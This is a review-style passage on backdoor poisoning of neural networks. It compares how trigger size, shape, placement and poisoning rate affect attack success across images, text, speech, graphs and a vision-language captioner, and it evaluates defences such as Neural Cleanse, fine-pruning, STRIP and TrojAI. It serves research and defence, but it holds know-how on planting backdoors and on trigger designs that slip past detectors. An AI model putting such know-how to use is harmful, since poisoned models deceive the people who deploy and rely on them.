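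The researchers used the same poisoning rates for the ten-word and thirty-word datasets. The larger dataset has about 2.7 times as many recordings, so the maximum number of poisoned recordings rose from 200 to 547. The attack on the LSTM worked better with thirty words, and the researchers suspect this is because more recordings were poisoned. Manoj and Blum's theory is consistent with that explanation, because the number of poisoned examples it requires does not depend on the number of clean ones. A comparison between datasets of different sizes may therefore be unfair even when the poisoning rates match.

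With correct labels, the sound attack failed on both networks. Longer tones helped slightly on the convolutional network with thirty words.

### Graphs and tables

To attack a whole graph, the researchers inserted a small random graph into it as the trigger and measured the trigger's size in nodes. Nodes have no order, so this kind of trigger has no position.

On the molecule dataset, with a poisoning rate of 15%, the attack's success rate peaked with a five-node trigger and fell slightly with larger ones. It stayed above 90% throughout, and the researchers draw no general conclusion from such small differences. Of the 2,000 molecules, 1,600 belong to one class. If that class was the target and the test included molecules from it, a trigger with no effect could have had a success rate of around 80%.

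The trigger's content made more difference. A second attack adapted the trigger, a small graph, to each graph it was inserted into. On TRIANGLES, where the task is to count triangles, the adaptive trigger succeeded 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 86% to 88% for a fixed one. It also lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 3.2 for the fixed trigger.

In the single-node tests, the network predicts a paper's topic from its words and its citations. Each paper in Cora has a list of 1,433 entries, one per word, with a 1 if the word occurs and a 0 if it does not. The attacker sets between 5 and 25 of these entries to 1, picking them at random because earlier work had found that the choice hardly mattered.

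The number of entries made no obvious difference to attack success or clean accuracy. There was room for improvement, since with five entries the attack on one type of graph network succeeded 72% of the time on Cora and 78% on CiteSeer. Success generally rose with the poisoning rate. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, a larger trigger should have helped in the same way, so the lack of an obvious effect from trigger size counts against that model. The researchers offer no explanation. Graph networks combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, so perhaps the clean neighbours limit the effect of changing a single node.

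This test also shows what trigger size means for data in a table, because each paper is a row and each word is a column. In a bank's table of loan applications, the trigger's size would be the number of columns whose values the attacker chose, and its strength would be how unusual those values are. A common age and a common postcode could form a rare combination, so a trigger of two ordinary values might still stand out. Placement would be the choice of columns. Columns have no natural neighbours, so a trigger in a table can't be shifted slightly, as a patch in an image can be moved by two pixels.

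### Poisoning rate and clean accuracy

Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues conclude that, across all four kinds of input, the poisoning rate influences success more than anything else they varied. Abad and colleagues found that trigger size matters more for images. The ranges they tested may explain the disagreement. Abad and colleagues increased both the patch's area and the number of poisoned images fourfold. In their later image tests, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues increased the area ninefold but the number of poisoned images 34-fold, from 25 to 850, which made the poisoning rate much more likely to show a large effect. The networks also differed, because Abad and colleagues froze most of the layers in theirs.

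Clean accuracy barely changed for images, text and sound. The largest average fall was 0.3 percentage points for images, 0.6 for text and 0.2 for sound, and several backdoored models were slightly more accurate than the clean ones. These averages combine all trigger sizes, but the R/√6 calculation used for the sweep by Abad and colleagues shows that the average accuracies for the three patch sizes can differ by at most about 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on Fashion-MNIST.

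### The same triggers on different networks

Koffas's master's thesis (2021) covers images, text and sound, with three networks for each. According to its abstract, larger triggers are associated with higher attack success in almost all cases, while the effect of trigger position depends on the network. The thesis shares its main title with the traffic-sign study by Rehman and colleagues.

The thesis includes tests with very few poisoned examples, where trigger size can make the most difference. The table shows results for a square trigger in the middle of CIFAR-10 images, with 10 of the 50,000 training images poisoned, and for a trigger phrase in the middle of film reviews, with 75 of 25,000 reviews poisoned.

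| Trigger | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (side in pixels) | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | – |
| Success rate | 26.5% | 60.3% | 81.0% | 89.9% | – |
| Phrase (words) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Success rate | 31.2% | 48.4% | 57.3% | 67.3% | 74.6% |

Each increase in the square's size adds more pixels than the last but raises success by less, so the curve levels off, as the theory predicts. With 50 or more poisoned images, every size worked well.

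The trigger's shape mattered too. Averaged over different poisoning rates and lengths of training, attacks with a 64-pixel square succeeded 61% to 64% of the time, depending on the square's position. Attacks with a 64-pixel line, two pixels high and as wide as the image, succeeded 70% to 76% of the time. Koffas explains this by counting how many positions of the network's 3 × 3 filter overlap the trigger, which is 100 for the square and 136 for the line. For the largest triggers, the counts are closer, at 361 and 373, and so are the success rates.

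This resembles the count of windows that a tone touches. However, the published counts include some filter positions beyond the image's edge. Without those, a line touches 96 positions at the top of the image and 128 in the middle, which fits the finding that the middle was the best place for a line. The count fits the results for small squares less well. An 8 × 8 square touches 81 positions in a corner and 100 in the middle, but it did slightly worse in the middle.

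At 17 × 17 pixels, the order reversed, and the square succeeded 95% of the time in the middle and 87% in the corners. On another network, ResNet-18, the middle was best for squares of every size. The images and triggers were the same for both networks, so the best position must depend partly on the network.

The evidence on sound is weaker than the abstract suggests. The thesis tested a 21 kHz tone lasting between 150 and 600 milliseconds, on only four command words. On the first of the three networks, longer continuous tones raised average success by about 10%. On the deepest network, all the triggers did about equally well. Koffas suggests that MFCCs keep little information about time. But the software computed 87 windows for each one-second recording, which is enough to locate a tone fairly precisely. A likelier reason is that even the shortest tone, at 150 milliseconds, was almost twice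 as long as the longest tone in the later four-domain comparison, where duration did matter.

### Averaging over positions

The thesis and a later paper also study a network layer called global average pooling. Many networks produce a list of features for each position in the input, such as each word in a text or each area of an image. A network without this layer usually has a separate weight for every feature at every position. Global average pooling instead averages each feature over all positions, and the network applies one weight to that average.

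Suppose a trigger raises a feature by δ at m of T positions. If each position has its own weight, the score changes by δ times the sum of the weights at those m positions. Training on a trigger at the end adjusts only the weights there, so a trigger at the beginning may do nothing. If the model averages the feature over all positions and applies a shared weight w, the score changes by wδm/T, which is proportional to the trigger's length and doesn't depend on its position.

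Two of the text networks in the thesis behave much as this argument suggests. The network in the table above averages immediately after the embedding, and its success rate rose almost linearly with the number of trigger words. Position mattered little except at the end, where cutting reviews to 250 words removed some of the triggers. The second network keeps only the strongest response to any phrase in the review, so a trigger needs to produce just one strong response. Its success rate was nearly the same for one word as for five. How a network combines positions can therefore affect whether trigger size matters, as well as whether placement does.

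In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) tested whether averaging lets a trigger work in positions where it never appeared in training. They trained each network with the trigger in one position, tested it with the trigger in others, and repeated every experiment ten times.

- Sound: in a large convolutional network, a 150-millisecond tone worked in every position tested when the network had the averaging layer. Without it, the attack succeeded only when the tone was in the same place as in training.
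- Text: averaging made position almost irrelevant, but success did not pass 65%. Training for longer than normal raised it to 85%.
- Images: success was at least 90% when the patch stayed in place. When the patch moved, averaging raised success to at most about 33%.

Koffas, Picek and Conti explain the image result by saying the convolutional layers discard information about position before the averaging. But then a moved patch should have worked without averaging, and it didn't.

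The depth of the layers before the average may be a better explanation. In the text network, each averaged value depends on one word. In the first sound network in the thesis, it depends on at most 21 of the 87 windows. In the image network, it can depend on an area of up to 36 × 36 pixels, which is larger than the whole 32 × 32 image. Each value can therefore reflect where the patch lies relative to the edges, and averaging does not remove that information. Averaging should make placement matter less when it happens before the network has combined distant parts of the input.

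Averaging can also protect a network. In a small speech network with 30 words, it cut the number of weights by 92%, and the attack then failed even with the tone in its original place. The text network poses a similar problem for the attacker, because five trigger words make up only 2% of the average over 250 words. Koffas, Picek and Conti conclude that the right conditions for a movable trigger are very rare. The network has to be large enough to learn the trigger but small enough not to learn too much detail about the trigger's position.

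### Patches in an image-captioning model

*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* gives the clearest example of trigger size and placement making little difference. The backdoored model describes a picture correctly but adds the attacker's sentence to the caption when a small patch is present. The table shows the share of triggered captions that included the sentence, for every placement except the random one.

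| Position | 15 × 15 pixels | 20 × 20 | 25 × 25 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Upper right | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Lower left | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Lower right | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Centre | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The attack almost always succeeded even with the smallest patch, and the average failure rate fell steadily from 1.3% to 0.1% as the patch grew. In a separate test, however, a 10-pixel patch succeeded 99.7% of the time and a 15-pixel patch 96.8%, so differences of a few points can arise for reasons other than patch size.

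The ceiling is unsurprising because *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* used 3,000 clean pictures and 3,000 copies with the trigger, so half of the training data was poisoned. The attacker also controlled the training. The image and text studies found the largest effects of trigger size at poisoning rates below 1%, so testing this model with 10 or 20 poisoned pictures would show much more about the effect of size.

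The quality of captions for clean pictures did not vary consistently with the patch's size. On a standard measure of agreement with human captions, the average over the five positions was 110.5 for both the smallest and the largest patch, compared with 113.5 for a clean model.

### The evidence by domain

Apart from the captioning study, these comparisons share a lead author and often the same datasets, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. None of them includes a driving model. The table summarizes their findings.

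| Input | Does success rise with size? | Shape | Does placement matter? | Does size affect clean accuracy? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes, when few images are poisoned | Steep, then level | Depends on the network | Little or no effect | Fairly strong: several networks, and separate sweeps agree |
| Text | Usually | Nearly linear with averaging, flat when the network keeps only the strongest response | Depends on the network | No clear effect | Moderate: two datasets and small networks |
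| Sound | Yes for tones of 20–80 ms, weakly for 150–600 ms | Rises, then levels off | The end is best for the LSTM, with little effect in convolutional networks | No clear effect | Moderate: one collection of short commands |
| Whole graphs | Unclear | Slight peak at five nodes | Not defined | Smallest loss at five nodes | Weak: one dataset and one network |
| Single nodes (columns) | No | Flat, in some cases well below 100% | Little effect in earlier work | No clear effect | Limited: two datasets, with high poisoning rates |
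| Image captions | Barely | Near 100% at every size | Very little | No clear effect | Weak: half the training data was poisoned |

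## What defence tests and literature surveys show

### Why clean accuracy is not enough

A test of clean accuracy contains no triggered inputs, so a good result shows only that the model does its ordinary job. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in four image classifiers, using white squares that covered 1% to 2% of the image. (They are not the team behind the statistical theory of backdoors.) The attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. Three of the classifiers had clean accuracy 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower than clean models. The fourth, which recognizes faces, was 2.6 points lower, or 17 extra mistakes on 650 test images. Someone who downloads the face model sees an accuracy of 95.7% and has no clean version to compare it with.

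Testing every possible trigger is impractical, even if the trigger is small. A 4 × 4 square fits in 625 positions on a 28 × 28 image. If its pixels can only be black or white, it has 65,536 possible patterns, which makes about 41 million triggers. A real attacker can also choose the size, shape and shades. Defenders therefore need either an efficient way to search for the trigger or some other sign of the backdoor.

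### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which dates from 2019, relies on the fact that a trigger sends inputs from every class to the same label. In a clean digit classifier, it should take a large change to turn any image into a "seven". If the classifier has a backdoor for "seven", a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The method has three steps:

1. Pick a label, then use gradient descent to find a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn clean images into that label. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered image is (1 − m)x + mΔ. A value of 1 replaces the pixel and a value of 0 leaves it alone.
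2. Keep the mask small by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the mask's values, to the classification loss. The software adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the images still change label. The sum is roughly the number of pixels replaced.
3. Repeat this for every label and check whether any label has an unusually small mask.

For the final check, the software finds the median mask size and each mask's distance from it. A label's anomaly index is its mask's distance divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. If the index is above 2 and the mask is smaller than the median, the label probably has a backdoor.

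Suppose the masks for nine clean digit labels are 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels in size. The tenth label has a backdoor with a 4 × 4 trigger, and the search recovers all 16 pixels. The median size is 82.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5, so the tenth label's index is 66.5/(1.4826 × 12.5) = 3.6, well above the threshold. With a 7 × 7 trigger, which covers 6% of the image, the mask would be 49 pixels and the index only 1.8, so Neural Cleanse would miss the backdoor.

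Whether Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor depends on the trigger's size compared with the smallest pattern that would fool a clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) that such a pattern is an adversarial patch. In their view, Neural Cleanse assumes that these patches are large relative to the image and that triggers are small.

### Large and spread-out triggers

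A large trigger doesn't always break this assumption, because the search may find a smaller pattern that sets off the same backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested four classifiers of their own and two backdoored face networks from Liu, Ma and colleagues. The triggers for the face networks cover about 7% of the image.

| Model | Planted trigger (pixels) | Share of area | Recovered mask (pixels) |
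|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 2.0% | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 1.6% | 15 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 1.0% | 23 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 1.1% | 171 |
| Face network, square trigger | 3,481 | 6.9% | 311 |
| Face network, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 7.2% | 574 |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models were below 2. For the two largest triggers, the recovered masks were 6 to 11 times smaller than the originals. Wang, Yao and colleagues say this is because the attack ties the backdoor to particular neurons, which many patterns can excite. A large trigger should therefore be harder to detect only if most of it must be present to activate the backdoor.

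The method also flagged some labels that had no backdoor, including 23 in the model that recognises 1,283 people. Some of these flags may reflect natural weaknesses. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a similar case in which the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for "airplane" looked like an aeroplane.

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes Neural Cleanse as unstable when the trigger's size, shape or pattern varies, and as needing carefully tuned settings. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found in tests on handwritten digits that the trigger's size can affect whether Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor.

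Spread-out triggers are a problem because the mask's size depends more on how many pixels change than on how visible the change is. A faint reflection can alter much of the image, and *Pick your Poison* notes that such a trigger can go unflagged even when the search reconstructs it. But in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), Neural Cleanse detected triggers designed to be invisible, as long as they worked on inputs from every class.

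### Applying the search to sound and driving

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Applying their method to speech would require a new measure of trigger size, and the result could depend on which measure is chosen. FlowMur's trigger, for example, is very large by duration (half the recording) but very small by energy (a thousandth of the speech's).

Measuring energy might not solve the problem either. Since FlowMur's sound also misleads clean networks, a search might find quiet sounds that work for many labels. The backdoored label would then stand out less.

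The mask formula represents a trigger as a fixed pattern pasted over a fixed part of the recording. It can't represent some triggers, such as a stretched word, because stretching changes the timing of everything in the word. A random starting time is less of a problem, because a trigger that works at any moment also works at whichever moment the search tries.

The method also needs a list of labels to go through. A command recognizer has one, but a transcription system and a steering model do not. An object detector has a list of classes, but a backdoor that makes objects vanish has no target class in that list.

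Some speech defences, such as a low-pass filter against ultrasonic tones or the speech-only filter in *Hidden in the Noise*, clean the recording instead of searching for a trigger. They do not depend on the trigger's duration, but they cannot remove a trigger that is part of the voice.

### The same trigger format for every attack

Results for different attacks are hard to compare because researchers define triggers differently. Pang and colleagues note, for example, that the original tests of Liu, Ma and colleagues' attack and the later Latent Backdoor attack used triggers that differed in shape, size and transparency, as well as different datasets and networks. Their *TROJANZOO* benchmark defines every trigger by its mask, transparency and pattern, so testers can use the same settings for different attacks.

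Putting attacks into a common format for comparison can also change how they work. In *TROJANZOO*, Neural Cleanse gave a reflection attack an anomaly index of 2.48, high enough to flag it. The triggers in that comparison appear to have been 3 × 3 patches, which would confine the reflection to nine pixels instead of spreading it across the image, so the result may not contradict the concern about reflections.

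Pang and colleagues also tested two filters that check each image while the model is in use. NEO covers one part of the image at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. STRIP blends the image with a clean one and checks whether the model's confidence stays unusually high, since a trigger can dominate the blend. When both filters were set to reject 5% of clean images, NEO caught 29% of images with a *BadNets* trigger and STRIP caught 7%, hardly more than its false alarm rate.

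At a given transparency, NEO consistently detected more 6 × 6 triggers than 3 × 3 ones, while trigger size affected STRIP less. NEO has to find a place where covering the image changes the model's prediction, and a larger trigger makes this easier. An attacker who enlarges a trigger to make it more reliable may therefore also make it easier to detect. However, when Pang and colleagues adapted an attack to particular defences, larger triggers made it more effective, so the trade-off holds only for attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

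### Fine-pruning on spoken digits

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that clean inputs barely activate. The method runs clean inputs through the model and removes the least active neurons from its last convolutional layer. It then fine-tunes the model by continuing to train it on clean data. These steps do not depend on the trigger's size.

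The method was tested on the spoken-digit task of Liu, Ma and colleagues, with 300 poisoned recordings added to 3,000 clean ones. The trigger was a noise that made the network answer with the next digit up, so that "three" became "four".

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 99.0% | 43.5% |
| Pruning only | about 95% | 13% |
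| Fine-pruning (both) | 98.8% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning alone left much of the backdoor in place because training on clean data hardly changes neurons that clean data do not activate. Pruning removed most of those neurons but lowered accuracy by about four points, and fine-tuning then restored nearly all of that loss. An attack designed to survive pruning succeeded against pruning alone, but its success rate fell to 0% after fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning.

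The method was less effective on a traffic-sign detector, where the attack's success rate fell from 99.1% to 28.8%. That test counted any wrong answer on a triggered sign as a successful attack, and some of the remaining errors may have come from the sticker covering part of the sign.

The speech test is eight years old and used one network, one noise and ten words. Later results on images suggest that how well fine-pruning works depends heavily on the attack. In Pang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning cut the success rate of BadNets from 93% to 10%, but Latent Backdoor still succeeded 72% of the time.

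Removing one backdoor can also leave a model with new weaknesses. Pang and colleagues tried unlearning, which retrains a model on triggered images with their correct labels. Neural Cleanse then found no backdoor, but a second detector found that a pattern of about 16 pixels could now produce any of the ten labels at least 94% of the time. Before unlearning, that detector had found a backdoor for only one label.

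### A review of 183 defence papers

*The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, covers 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. Images were the most common type of data throughout, though text became more common from 2022. The review gives no separate count for speech or driving. Of the 160 defences it classifies by data type, 140 work on only one type.

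The tests were narrow even within images:

- Datasets: more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. (The review's conclusion says that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is a stronger claim.)
- Attacks: the most common were *BadNets* and Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the image. Both date from 2017, and none of the five most common attacks is more recent than 2021.
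- Attackers: only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.
- Clean accuracy: 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported it.

A defence can stop a backdoor attack but leave the model too inaccurate to use. Abad and colleagues found several such cases in their own experiments, which covered 15 defences, five attacks, four networks and three image datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a poisoning rate of 1%, a defence called AIBD cut the average attack success rate to 0.1% but left clean accuracy at 2.9%. BadExpert kept clean accuracy at 82.1%, but the attacks still succeeded 73.9% of the time. Trap and Replace had a clean accuracy of 55.2% and an attack success rate of 18.1%.

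Many defences that worked on handwritten digits failed on larger images. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence, Metasift, kept attack success at 1% or less while preserving useful accuracy, at about 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, Metasift left clean accuracy at about 12%. The researchers used each defence's default settings, which they say probably understates how well some of them work. When they repeated one test ten times, the attack success rate varied considerably for more than half of the defences.

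Abad and colleagues also tested three detectors, including Neural Cleanse. The detectors generally found successful BadNets backdoors but missed those from Narcissus, an attack that keeps the correct labels. The experiments compared types of trigger but did not vary size separately, so they do not show how trigger size affects each detector.

There is very little direct evidence here on speech and driving. The main speech result concerns spoken digits. The traffic-sign tests are closer to driving, but most use cropped signs, and none involves tracking an object through a moving scene.

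### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a larger programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted its public leaderboard. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organizers tested them on models the teams had not seen. According to Pang and colleagues, TrojAI provided more than 10,000 backdoored models, but its attacks were fixed, so it could not test detectors against attackers who adapt.

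The final report on *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models, but it takes a lot of computing. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running any inputs. It is faster and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison.

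Weight analysis doesn't require a definition of trigger size, which could make it useful for sound. The review by Abad and colleagues also suggests this, since 70% of the defences that work on several kinds of data examine a model's parameters, compared with 44% of those that work on only one. The method might therefore suit a small command recognizer, but it is probably less suitable for Whisper and similar models, because Reese and colleagues report that it becomes much less effective on large, complex networks.

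They also found that a detector built for one kind of data often fails on another, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt. The programme covered triggers in images, text, reinforcement learning and cyber security, and some teams worked on object detection, but the report has no section on speech. Its executive summary gives no detection rates by trigger size.

Models can also develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that come from learning misleading shortcuts in ordinary data. For example, a model might associate cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show them together. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without tampering with the model. In speech recognition, a search for a "seven" trigger in a clean network might find an "sss" sound. A detector that finds a small, effective trigger has therefore found a weakness, but not necessarily an attack.

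### Backdoors in real products

In the speech and driving experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so their results show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone has attacked a product that people use.

A lack of publicly known cases would be weak evidence that products are free of backdoors. Defences such as Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning need access to the model, which customers of a speech service or owners of a car usually don't have. A triggered error can also look like an ordinary one. If a car misses a stop sign because of a sticker, investigators may blame poor light, and the sticker may be gone by the time they arrive. A sound used as a trigger leaves no trace unless the system saved the recording.

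Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a product has a backdoor, and a 10% chance that the backdoor, if it existed, would have been discovered by now. Hearing of no discovery should lower their estimate only to about 4.5%.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against backdoors that ordinary inputs often set off, such as some of those in *You Are the Trigger*, than against those with rare triggers. Users of a busy transcription service would probably notice the same strange phrase appearing repeatedly. People would be much less likely to notice a backdoor that responds only to a rare sound, or to a sticker that exists in one place.
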